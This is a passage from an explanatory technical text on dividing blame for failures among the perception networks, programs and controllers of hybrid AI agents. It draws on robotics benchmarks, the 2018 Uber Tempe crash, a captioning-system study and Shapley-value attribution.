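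Ground-truth perception can't fix a program that never calls perception. In the Cube Re-stack task, the program has to check how the cubes are arranged before moving them, but when the models were given a simple instruction and no picture of the scene, they wrote no code to check. Fu and colleagues ended up testing all the models on this task only in the tiers that allow several rounds of code.

### Why they trained on exact state

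Fu and colleagues also used S1 to train a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning on three tasks. The model writes several programs for the same task, each program runs in the simulator, and training makes the programs that scored above the group's average more likely.

This works badly if good programs often fail for reasons other than their code. Suppose a correct stacking program succeeds 60 percent of the time with camera input, while a program that forgets to close the gripper never succeeds. Two in five runs of the correct program then get the same zero reward as the faulty one, and those runs push the model away from correct code. This is the same attribution problem that an investigator faces, but here it arises during training. Fu and colleagues call it ambiguity in credit assignment, and they trained on S1 to avoid it.

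They then tested the trained model with real perception modules, using S2 in simulation and a physical Franka arm. The table gives success rates in percent, from 100 trials per task in simulation or 25 on the real arm.

| | Lift, simulated | Stack, simulated | Wipe, simulated | Lift, real | Stack, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 4 | 30 | 24 | 12 |
| After training | 80 | 44 | 93 | 84 | 76 |
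| Human-written program | 93 | 73 | 100 | 92 | 84 |

The perception modules were the same before and after training, so the improvement came from the programs. Before training, the model often skipped steps. One program for putting a red cube on a green one found both cubes, then moved the empty gripper over the green cube and opened it. A better detector would not have fixed this, because the program never picked up the red cube. After training, the program picked up the red cube first and calculated the release height from the sizes of the two cubes instead of assuming 5 centimetres.

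This was not obviously going to transfer, since some of Chen, Zhu and colleagues' agents did worse because they had started with exact positions. Lifting and stacking cubes are probably forgiving enough that this matters little. Stacking even worked better on the real arm than in the simulator, so the S2 figures don't reliably show how much imperfect perception reduces performance on a physical robot.

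### Keeping perception and replacing the program

The opposite ablation keeps the networks and replaces the program. Seven of the CaP-X researchers, each with at least two years' experience programming robots, wrote a script for each task and tier using the same functions that the models had. Their scripts averaged 88.5 percent in the single-turn tiers. According to the project page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, the best models averaged a little over 30 percent, 56 points behind the human scripts.

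So the functions, including the networks behind them, were good enough for a success rate of nearly 90 percent when a program used them well. Perception could still be responsible for failures in more than the remaining 11.5 percent of runs, because some failures can be fixed by improving either perception or the program. Suppose SAM3 outlines the wrong object and a model's program grasps it. A correct outline would have made that run succeed, and so would a program that looked again from another angle. The run would count as a gain in both ablations, so the perception gap and the program gap can add up to more than the total number of failures.

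The 56-point gap also reflects debugging as well as skill. The human programmers ran their scripts, read the error messages and fixed the bugs until the scripts were reliable. This took a few hours for lifting or stacking a cube, and two to three weeks per task for peg insertion and the two-arm handover. The models had a single attempt, so the gap can fairly be described as the gain from a thoroughly debugged program.

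Fu and colleagues built CaP-Agent0 by giving models several rounds of feedback, a library of helper functions and the chance to combine several drafts. It averaged 68 percent over the seven tasks. It did about as well as the human-written programs or better on four of them, but failed all 100 trials of peg insertion.

*Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) describes a hand-written routine for the same peg task that also relied on SAM3's detections and succeeded 41 times in 50, so SAM3 did not make the task impossible. But the routine had some built-in knowledge of the part's shape and used a different controller from the benchmark's. The rise from 0 to 82 percent therefore doesn't show how much the program alone contributed. Finding out would require running the new routine with the old controller.

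CaP-X shows why several components often need replacing at once. On a harder set of tasks with crowded scenes, SAM3 often outlined the can of tomato sauce when the program called it to find the can of alphabet soup. CaP-Agent0 put the soup in the basket in only 2 percent of trials when the objects had changed places. A perception oracle would end the confusion between the cans, but it would not stop the arm from knocking over other objects. Fu and colleagues report that this also happened, because the robot often approached at an angle and its motion planning did not account for collisions.

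### What RoboARC's Privileged regime adds

The puzzles in *RoboARC*, such as separating two interlocked pieces or passing a key through a row of slotted plates, depend on tight geometry. Each of the 90 tasks comes in two regimes with the same scene, physics and grader. In the Standard regime, a coding agent receives camera images with depth and readings from the robot's joints, and gets one attempt. In the Privileged regime, it can read the simulator's full state and reset the scene as often as it likes. The table gives average success rates in percent over three runs of every task.

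| Agent's model | Standard | Privileged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 | 85.6 | 43.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34.8 | 81.1 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30.7 | 73.3 | 42.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29.3 | 80.7 | 51.4 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 7.0 | 31.5 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 5.6 | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |

GLM 5.3 Flash has almost no gap because it rarely solves these puzzles even when it is given the position of every object. The small gap doesn't mean that its perception is good. In one failed run, it mistook a post for the ring it was supposed to grasp, and the gripper closed on air.

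The gap also depends on the task. For GPT-6 Astra it is 75 points in assembly and 10 in untangling, so a benchmark with more assembly tasks and fewer untangling tasks would have made perception look more important.

The 43-point gap can't be attributed to imperfect vision alone, because an agent in the Privileged regime can also rehearse. In solved trials there, the agent used a median of seven rollouts (stretches of simulation between resets) before submitting a single finished trajectory. To separate these advantages, RoboARC took 15 rigid puzzles that GPT-6 Astra had earlier solved in the Privileged regime but failed in the Standard one, restored one kind of information at a time, and ran every puzzle three times. The table gives success rates in percent.

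| Information given back | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 42.2 |
| Poses (positions and orientations) | 28.9 | 51.1 |
| Part geometry | 37.8 | 51.1 |
| Poses and geometry | 60.0 | 73.3 |
| Poses, geometry and internal state | 71.1 | 93.3 |

Resets alone add 18 points, though they don't involve perception. Poses and geometry together add 36, twice the sum of their separate effects. The proposed explanation is that a robot can plan a simple pick from a part's pose, but must also know its shape to move it through a narrow gap. This is plausible, but the extra 17.8 points have a standard error of 9, so they are only about two standard errors from zero.

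Some of the joint gain may instead come from learning where the simulator permits a grasp, which no camera could show. In these puzzles, the simulator lets the gripper hold a part firmly only if the fingers touch it within a designated region. The Standard instructions give each region's radius but not its centre. The "part geometry" condition reveals the full region, but in coordinates measured from the part, so an agent that doesn't know the part's pose can't easily turn them into a place to put the fingers. A run that provided shapes and poses but hid the grasp regions would show whether this is so.

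Exact poses add 4 points if the agent has nothing else and 22 if it already has the geometry, so the contribution of pose estimation depends on what else the agent has. Privileged access had already been decisive once on each of these 15 puzzles, so the gains would probably be smaller over all 90.

### Few perception errors, large perception gains

RoboARC attributes only 5 percent of failed attempts in the Standard regime to perception. This need not conflict with the large gain from poses and geometry, because the two figures measure different things.

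Much of the difference comes from the labelling rule, which counts only a wrong position or size as a perception error. A wrongly estimated shape is labelled as the problem it caused, such as a planned path that collides or a grip that slips. The planning and execution labels therefore include an unknown number of errors that began with vision. The labels also cover seven agents and many kinds of task, while the experiment covers one agent on 15 puzzles.

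Correct information can also help when the agent made no identifiable mistake. An agent unsure of a part's shape may choose a cautious motion that doesn't work, or spend its time measuring. Giving it the shape removes the problem, although a reviewer would have found no false estimate.

RoboARC also compared what agents wrote down about parts with the simulator's true values. In 314 trials, the best estimate of a part's position was off by a median of 1.5 millimetres. In 208 trials, the best estimate of the box around a part was off by a median of 13.9 millimetres on its worst side. The paper takes this as support for the view that agents know where the parts are but not what shape they are.

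That fits the result for poses alone, but the evidence on shape is weaker than it looks. The box estimates were about equally bad in solved and failed trials. If misjudged extent were the main cause of failure, the solved trials should have had better boxes. Perhaps nearly all the boxes were poor and other factors decided the outcome, or perhaps a box is too crude to capture what matters about a hook. The experiment that supplied the information is better evidence than the comparison of errors, because it changed what the agent knew while keeping the puzzles the same.

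### Perfect control

In a simulator, a developer can also test how an agent would do if every movement went as intended. The developer can replace `grasp()` with code that attaches the nearest object to the gripper, or `place()` with code that moves the cup straight to the tray. In the coffee run, a perfect `place()` would prevent the spill, but the robot would still clear away a full cup because that part of the failure comes from an earlier step.

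A perfect controller can make a task easier in ways that no real controller could match. RoboARC has a test close to this, in which a standard motion planner moves the puzzle piece with no robot holding it. The planner received the exact geometry and the goal, and it found a route on 17 of 36 puzzles. RoboARC then checked 31 such routes, on nine of the puzzles, with a robot arm attached. The arm could not carry out any of them, because 24 went beyond its reach or joint limits and 7 drove the robot into the puzzle or the table.

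An agent can fail on the robot but succeed with a free-floating piece because its program chose a route or grasp that would require the arm to move past its limits. A better controller would not fix this failure, although the comparison makes it look like a control problem. The program would need to choose a different route or grasp.

### How an oracle can mislead

The simplest way to inflate the gap is to let the oracle report objects that no camera could see. In one CaP-X demonstration, a robot controlled by CaP-Agent0 searches three upturned cups for a lime hidden under one of them. An oracle that returned the lime's position would replace the search with a single grasp. The gap would then measure the benefit of skipping the search, which no improvement in the detector can provide. For a test of vision, the oracle should return only objects visible in the current image, with their true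 positions.

RoboARC's internal state raises the same issue. It includes joint velocities and readings from inside the puzzle's mechanism, and it added 11 points without resets and 20 with them. A better camera would not produce all of that gain. The baseline can also contain privileged information. Even in the Standard regime, agents can read from the simulator how deeply two objects press into each other, which a physical robot could not measure directly.

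Programs written for noisy input may also mishandle exact input. The system in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* merges similar detections, which is sensible when a network detects the same handle twice. An oracle produces no duplicates, so merging can only introduce errors, such as combining two handles that are close together.

The format of the oracle's output also matters. CaP-X programs typically take the outline with the highest confidence score. If an oracle returns two red cubes and gives both a score of 1.0, Python's `max` picks whichever comes first in the list, so the order in which the simulator stores its objects determines which cube the robot lifts. This could raise or lower the success rate for reasons unrelated to the quality of perception.

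An oracle also leaves parts of the program unused. For wiping up a spill, CaP-Agent0 wrote code that first queries a pointing network for the "brown spill". If that fails, it queries SAM3 for a "stain", and then for "brown liquid". With perfect perception, the first query always succeeds, so a bug in the other two would never appear. A developer can reduce this problem by making the oracle less accurate in steps, for example by shifting positions by 2, 5 and 10 millimetres or leaving out one object in twenty. The results also show how accurate a detector has to be before further improvement stops helping.

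Similar success rates can hide different failures. GLM 5.3 Flash solved 11 of 270 trials in the Standard regime and 12 in the Privileged one. It went from no solved assembly trials to three, lost its only success in guiding parts through narrow passages, and solved one fewer untangling trial. With numbers this small, the changes may well be luck. But even in larger tests, an oracle can leave the score unchanged by rescuing some runs and spoiling others. The score can also stay the same when a run that used to fail at the detector now reaches the controller and fails there. Seeing no improvement, the developer might abandon work on a detector that the agent will need once somebody fixes the controller.

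## Dividing blame when errors interact

Replacing one component at a time gives a clear answer when a single component is responsible for a failure, but a much less clear one when several errors had to coincide or when correcting one error exposes another. In a well-documented example from 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk.

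### The Tempe crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's recorded data. Its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
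| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

Classifying objects from sensor data is the part of a self-driving car that usually relies on trained networks. Explicit rules determined what the car did with each classification:

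- When an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions in predicting its path.
- An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.
- A vehicle or bicycle in a lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane.
- If avoiding a crash needed harder or more sudden braking than the design allowed, the software held back the brakes for one second. This gave it time to rule out a false alarm and gave the human operator time to take over.
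- If the permitted braking still could not prevent the crash after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gently.

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Because of the first three rules, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or about to move along the next lane. When it placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds were left, and the one-second delay used up most of that time.

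Several substitutions could have changed the outcome:

| Change | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The class is "pedestrian" throughout | The software keeps her earlier positions and may predict that she is crossing | The design rules |
| The classes stay wrong, but the software keeps her earlier positions | Her movement across the road may show up in the prediction | The design rules |
| The one-second delay is gone | The car still only slows gently, because the permitted braking can't prevent the crash | The design rules |
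| The delay is gone, and the car may brake just to soften a crash | Impact at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 | A rough calculation from the recorded speeds |
| Volvo's own emergency braking stays on | No crash in 17 of 20 simulated versions, and an impact below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors |
| The operator watches the road | She probably avoids the crash or hits the woman at a lower speed | NTSB's braking tests and study of sight lines |

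The two braking rules interact. Removing the delay alone would have achieved almost nothing, since the last rule would still have prevented hard braking. Changing both would have helped only a little, because the design also limited how quickly braking could build up.

However, the car could brake much harder than the software allowed. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres away. Police found that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from that speed in about 21 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. So different braking rules might have prevented the death, or at least made the impact much slower, even if the software had made all the same classification errors.

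"Perception failed" is therefore true but incomplete. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software had a series of positions for her. But when the classifier changed its label for her, the program discarded her earlier positions, which showed where she was going. A person pushing a bicycle at night is hard for any classifier to label, so a programmer should expect the label to change.

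Uber later reran the sensor data with newer software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. But the new version changed the classification, the path prediction and the braking rules together, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that it contained other changes too. The rerun therefore shows that the combined changes would have worked, but it can't show which of them were needed.

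The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than any of these components, as the probable cause. She had been distracted by video she was streaming on her phone. The agency listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors, and it states that it does not assign fault or blame.

### Correcting a captioning system by hand

The founding experiment on this problem used a lower-stakes system, so the researchers could correct its components separately and together. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studied a program that captions photographs using three learned components. A visual detector lists words for what it finds and scores each one. A language model, which never receives the photograph, turns the words into 500 candidate sentences. A reranker then compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

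The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrected output back into the system, let the remaining components run, and had people rate the new captions.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions (percent) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | |
| Visual detector | 68.0 | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6 | 15.8 |
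| All three | 86.9 | 29.1 |

Correcting the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had assumed would help most. This is a good reason to run the test instead of guessing.

The ranking of the components is less certain than it looks because people corrected them in different ways. For the language model, they could only delete sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense, so the 1.5 points measure the gain from filtering its output, not the gain from a much better language model. For the reranker, people picked the captions they thought fitted best, and other people then rated the result. A real reranker is unlikely to match human taste that closely.

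Correcting the reranker alone could satisfy people on at most about 81 percent of the photographs. People chose from the system's ten best captions, and for 19.2 percent of the photographs most of them found none suitable. Correcting all three components satisfied them on 86.9 percent, because correcting the two earlier components put better captions on the list.

The components interact on individual photographs, yet their three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. Some of the interactions probably cancel out in the average.

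### Entanglement and non-monotonic error

The caption for one photograph was "A blender sitting on top of a cake", but the photograph contained no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of 0.57. The language model wrote an implausible sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement, meaning that the quality of one component's output depends on what earlier components passed to it, and that the boundaries between their jobs are unclear.

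They conclude that nobody can separate the three components' effects on this error. That seems too pessimistic about causes. If somebody had deleted "blender" from the list, or if the reranker had chosen another sentence, the caption would very likely not have mentioned a blender. Several of the errors would therefore pass the but-for test.

Deciding which component was at fault is harder. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) attributes the difficulty to missing specifications and compares the captioning system with a program that calculates taxes. If the deductions are wrong because the income figure was wrong, the income component is to blame, since anyone can check each component's output against the tax rules. But no rule specifies how low a word's score must be before a reranker should avoid it.

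A second photograph, of a teddy bear, shows a non-monotonic error. The detector listed "teddy", "computer", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses", and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". There was no computer, so people removed that word from the list. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the teddy bear, which was worse, because there was no person either. According to Nushi and colleagues, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a person to wear them.

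However, Kästner and colleagues show that the correction removed "computer" and also set the score of every remaining word to 1.0, raising "glasses" from 0.63. The higher score may be why the caption mentioned the glasses. Removing "computer" without changing the other scores would have tested this.

Across all 1,000 photographs, correcting only the activities in the detector's list lowered satisfaction from 57.8 to 57.1 percent. A drop this small could be due to chance, but it may also have happened because the language model, when given a correct activity, sometimes wrote nonsensical captions such as "A woman holding an office".

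The same thing can happen when a programmer compensates for a network's consistent error. Suppose a detector always overestimates the distance to cups by two centimetres, and a programmer has added a line of code that subtracts two centimetres. If the detector were accurate, the gripper would close two centimetres short.

Here the remedy is to delete the line, but adapting the rest of the system does not always help. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one that makes a model better but makes a later model worse, even after somebody retrains the later model on the new output. They found such cases in a system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images, and they describe several ways this can happen:

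- The better model may discard information that the later one needs. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may improve by representing all dogs alike, which ruins it for a later model that has to tell breeds apart.
- The later model may be too simple to use the better output. For example, a classifier that can only draw straight lines may do worse when more accurate inputs call for a curved boundary.
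- The later model may need more training examples than it has.
- Two earlier models may become too similar. If an improved detector makes exactly the same mistakes as a second detector, the second one no longer adds anything.

The last case matters for any program that compares two detectors. Replacing the weaker detector with a copy of the stronger one improves that component, but it also removes the program's only way to catch the stronger one's errors.

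### The Shapley value

When components interact, the effect of correcting one depends on which others are already correct. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. It comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply it to the modules of language-model agents. For component i in a set N of components, the value is

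φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of components that leaves out i, and v(S) is the success rate with only the components in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. The second is the gain in success rate from adding i to S. The sum is therefore the average gain when i is added, taken over every order in which the components can be added one by one.

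The values always add up to the total gain. With two components, A and B, there are only two orders, so the formula becomes

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(B)]

The phrase "only the components in S" needs an interpretation, because an agent without a planner or a perception module may not run at all. Yang and colleagues replace each absent module with a version that runs on a small model, Llama 3 8B. Their values therefore measure the effect of replacing a weak module with a better one, rather than the effect of adding a missing module.

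### A document agent with and without two of its parts

*Perceive-Reason-Code* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about documents, from single-page infographics to long annual reports. The model, Qwen 3.5 27B, writes and runs short pieces of Python as it goes. The code can crop a region of a page and send it to a vision-language model, which returns text. In the main experiment, the same Qwen model is also the vision-language model.

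An agent had to find the difference between two figures on a crowded chart in a 181-page report. It first asked a vision model about the whole page, and the model returned 978.42 and 190.57, which were wrong. The agent then cropped the chart, enlarged it and asked again. This time the model returned 2,287.07 and 238.19, and Python subtracted them correctly. The success depended on both the code that cropped the page and the model call that read the enlarged chart.

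The experiment removed the code environment, the perception call, or both. Each version answered 80 questions eight times. The table gives average scores in percent.

| | Without the perception call | With the perception call |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the code environment** | 20.9 | 27.2 |
| **With the code environment** | 22.3 | 41.9 |

The full agent scores 21.0 points more than the version without the code environment or the perception call. Adding only the code environment to that version raises the score by 1.4 points, and adding only the perception call raises it by 6.3, for a total of just 7.7. Removing only the code environment from the full agent lowers the score by 14.7 points, and removing only the perception call lowers it by 19.6, for a total of 34.3. One could therefore correctly report the code environment's contribution as either 1.4 or 14.7 points.

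The Shapley values average the two:

code environment: ½ × 1.4 + ½ × 14.7 = 8.05

perception call: ½ × 6.3 + ½ × 19.6 = 12.95

These add up to 21.0. The interaction term measures what the two parts achieve together beyond their separate gains:

v(both) − v(code) − v(call) + v(neither) = 41.9 − 22.3 − 27.2 + 20.9 = 13.3

With two components, each one's Shapley value is its gain on its own plus half the interaction. The interaction here is 13.3 points, so the code environment gets 1.4 + 6.65 = 8.05 points and the perception call gets 6.3 + 6.65 = 12.95. Most of the code environment's credit therefore comes from its half of a gain that neither component produces alone. Splitting that gain equally is a convention, and no measurement could show that one component should get more of it.

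The figures also depend on how the experiment removed each part. Without the perception call, the agent still got images. It loaded pages into its own context one at a time when it had the code environment and received them all at once when it didn't. The conditions behind the 1.4 points therefore differ in how the agent viewed pages as well as in whether it had code.

The size of the interaction is fairly uncertain too. A variant of the full agent with a more general perception call scored 36.7 percent, and *Perceive-Reason-Code* treats the difference from the full agent's 41.9 as noise. Using 36.7 instead lowers the interaction from 13.3 to 8.1 points. That is still large compared with the gain from the code environment alone, so the main finding holds.

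### Changing the vision model or the reasoner

The same study used a smaller model to write the code and changed only the model behind the perception call. Moving to the 27-billion-parameter vision model raised the score by 7.9 points (interval 3.4 to 12.3) when a 9-billion-parameter model wrote the code, and by 8.6 points (interval 5.2 to 12.0) when a 4-billion-parameter model did. Each comparison is a clean test of the perception model's influence because the model that reasoned and wrote the code stayed the same. *Perceive-Reason-Code* concludes that the bottleneck is perception, not reasoning.

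The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion well, but not the second. With the 27-billion vision model, the agent scored about 21 percent using the 4-billion reasoner, 25 percent using the 9-billion one and 42 percent using the 27-billion one. With the 9-billion reasoner, replacing a weaker vision model with the 27-billion one raised the score from about 17 to 25 percent, and then switching to the 27-billion reasoner raised it to 42. In this order, the better reasoner adds about twice as much as the better vision model.

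The opposite order might give a different answer. Calculating Shapley values would require a fourth score, for the 27-billion-parameter reasoner with the weaker vision model. Both models may well limit the agent, since a stronger reasoner also chooses better regions to look at.

### Failures that need two errors

The Shapley value can also divide blame for a single failed run. In this case, the errors are the components, and v(S) is the probability of failure when the errors in S stay in place.

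If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, so a test that corrects one step at a time attributes 100 percent of the failure to each, for a total of 200 percent. Shah points out that the test can also understate a step's effect. If it redraws the second step at random while examining the first, the failure becomes rare whether or not the first step is corrected, so the first step seems to matter little.

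Shah's artificial example with two planted causes makes this concrete. The total effect to divide is 1 − q² = 0.91, where q is the chance that a redrawn step goes wrong, so q must be 0.3. The probabilities of failure follow from this:

- If both steps stay wrong, the run always fails, so v = 1.
- If one stays wrong and the other is redrawn, v = 0.3.
- If both are redrawn, v = 0.3² = 0.09.

With the other step held wrong, each step has an effect of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, for a total of 1.4. With the other step redrawn, each has an effect of 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, for a total of 0.42. Neither total equals 0.91. The Shapley value averages each step's two effects, giving (0.7 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455 per step, and these do add up to 0.91. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a third step that had no influence.

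Like the even split between grasp and planning in Xu and colleagues' labels, an equal Shapley split doesn't show whether the failure needed both errors or only one. Both cases of the robot that mistook a vase for a cup produce such a split. Write 1 if a correction prevents the failure and 0 if it does not:

| | Correct the first | Correct the second | Correct both | Shapley values | Interaction |
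|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and threshold, both errors needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ | −1 |
| Two detectors, either error enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ | +1 |

In the first case the developer can fix whichever error is easier to fix, and in the second the developer must fix both. Only the interaction, which here equals Sardianos and colleagues' statistic, distinguishes the two cases, so anyone who publishes Shapley values should also publish the interaction.

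The split also depends on what counts as one component. Suppose a crash needs three errors, one in a network and two in the program, and correcting any one of them would prevent it. Counted separately, each error gets a third of the blame, so the program gets two thirds. If the investigator treats the program as a single component, it gets half of the blame for the same crash. A statement such as "the program was 67 percent responsible" means little without a list of the components.

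### Removing a robot's controller or its orchestrator

Tests of a robot called VoLoAgent show how much these shares can vary between settings. In *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator is a vision-language model that plans the steps, watches the robot and calls tools. One tool is a learned controller, the vision-language-action model π0.5. Others find objects and carry out simpler grasping and placing routines. *VoLo* reports results for 126 long tasks in simulation, each run three times, and for 14 of those tasks on a real arm. The table gives success rates in percent.

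| System | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Orchestrator and tools, without the learned controller | 17.8 | 45.2 |
| Orchestrator and learned controller, without the other tools | 35.0 | 40.5 |
| Full system | 41.8 | 42.9 |

In simulation, removing the learned controller lowers the success rate by 24.0 points, and removing the orchestrator and its other tools lowers it by 29.2. The losses add up to 53.2 points, more than the full system's success rate, because many successes depended on both parts.

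A robot with neither part would not move, so its success rate is presumably zero. On that assumption, the Shapley values in simulation are 18.3 points for the learned controller and 23.5 for the orchestrator with its tools, and the interaction is 11.5 points. The interaction may come from cases like one the researchers describe, in which the controller went for the wrong object, the grasping routine moved the gripper to the right one, and the controller then completed the difficult pick.

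On the real robot, the same calculation gives the controller only 6.0 of 42.9 points, and the interaction is −16.6. The controller and the grasping routine now look like substitutes, since the robot does about as well without the controller as with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the grasping routine works better on real objects than simulated ones. But each system had only 42 real trials, too few to rule out an interaction of zero. The safest conclusion is that the controller's share in simulation may not carry over to a physical robot.

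Most of the benefit of orchestration also depended on having a capable model in the loop, so the orchestrator's share should not be credited to program logic. The orchestrator is a loop written in code, with a network making the choices inside it. With Claude Opus 4.6 in that role, the full system reached 41.8 percent success in simulation. When the researchers kept the tools and the loop but switched to a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, success fell to 20.0 percent, not far above the 12.6 percent of the controller alone.

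### Whether an average says what to repair

A developer wants to know what to change next in one agent, with its current mix of good and bad parts. A Shapley value averages a component's effect over combinations of parts, including many that nobody intends to build, and the component's effect in those may differ from its effect in the developer's agent.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, provides evidence for this objection. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an agent run by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The additions were tools, memory, planning instructions, step-by-step reasoning and reflection, which asks the model to evaluate its own work after each step. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several articles, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The Shapley values, on a scale where a perfect score is 1, were:

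| Addition | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Reflection has a slightly positive Shapley value on HotpotQA, but when Liu added it to an agent that had only tools, the average score over ten repetitions fell from 0.233 to 0.193. A developer who added reflection to that agent because its Shapley value was positive would have made the agent worse. With a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, though Liu ran that comparison only once.

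The example is less damaging than it first appears, because a value of +0.004 is practically zero and too small for its sign to guide a decision. The values also work quite well for choosing a whole set of components. On HotpotQA, keeping every addition with a positive value leaves tools, reasoning and reflection, which together scored 0.220. That is statistically indistinguishable from the best score of 0.233, while the agent with all five additions scored 0.177. On GSM8K, the same rule drops only planning and scores 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the best combination and 0.24 for all five. This test somewhat favors the values, because they come from the same questions as the scores.

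Yang and colleagues similarly report that combining modules with high Shapley values consistently improved performance, which supports using the values to choose between versions of a component.

Liu found that adding up the five separate effects explains 91.6 percent of the variation between combinations on HotpotQA, and concludes that developers can judge each component independently. That conclusion is too strong, because whether an agent has tools explains most of the variation by itself. Agents with tools averaged 0.204, and agents without them averaged 0.043. The remaining choices are harder, and the drop from adding reflection shows that their effects depend on context.

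Developers can best choose the next repair by weighing its gain in the present agent, v(present + repair) − v(present), against the resources it requires. If no single repair helps, they should try pairs before giving up. The experiments that produce Shapley values already measure the success rate of every combination, so the simplest solution is to publish those rates along with the averages.

The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so five components have 32 and ten have 1,024. Even the captioning experiment, with three components, reported only five of the eight combinations in its main comparison, too few for exact Shapley values. With many components, researchers have to sample some of the orders and accept wider intervals.

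Averaging over hypothetical combinations has the clear advantage of giving credit to backups. On an ordinary trip, with an attentive operator and correct predictions, Volvo's emergency braking would have added nothing to Uber's car, so a test that removed it would have found no effect. But an average that included combinations with a distracted operator and wrong predictions would have given it a positive value. Uber had switched the system off because its radar interfered with Uber's. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that both systems could run together.

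## Networks that do more or less than their function names say

Correcting or removing a component shows how much an agent depends on it, but not what the component does. Suppose somebody trains the table-clearing robot's detector further on recordings of successful runs, and it comes to report only empty cups. `ask()` then returns "yes" every time, and the robot leaves every full cup alone. Anyone reading the code would credit lines 5 and 6 for this, although the detector never passed them a full cup. If another developer reused `detect("cup")` to count the cups on a table, the count would miss the full ones.

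### When `find` also does the filtering

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, carried out the founding study of this problem. They worked with neural module networks, an older relative of hybrid agents in which the functions of a short program are small networks that researchers train together. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, the program is

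`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

`find` should mark every dog, `filter` should keep the black ones, and the sentence is true if the two counts match.

In one example with two dogs, one of them black, a basic network correctly answered "false" even though its `find[dogs]` had missed a dog. According to the study, two steps had merged, so `find` was already selecting only black dogs and `filter` had nothing left to remove. But if the later steps had then done what their names say, the counts of dogs and black dogs would both have been one, and the answer should have been "true". Presumably some later module was not doing what its name says either.

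Training did not discourage this, because the network learned only from whether its final answer was right, and any division of the work that gave right answers was as good as the intended one. `find` also received more information than its name suggests. Its input for "dogs" came from a language network that had read the whole sentence, so that input could already include information about "black". In another example, `find[llamas]` marked no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and no llama in the picture was eating.

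Subramanian and colleagues introduced the term module-wise faithfulness for how closely each module's output matches the function its name describes. To measure it, they needed the correct output of every step. Experts drew the boxes each module should return for 536 examples from NLVR2, the benchmark of statements about pairs of photographs. For 215 questions from DROP, which asks about passages of text and often requires arithmetic, annotators marked the words each module should select. The evaluation used only correct programs, so a badly written program could not lower the score.

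### A counter that can see the picture

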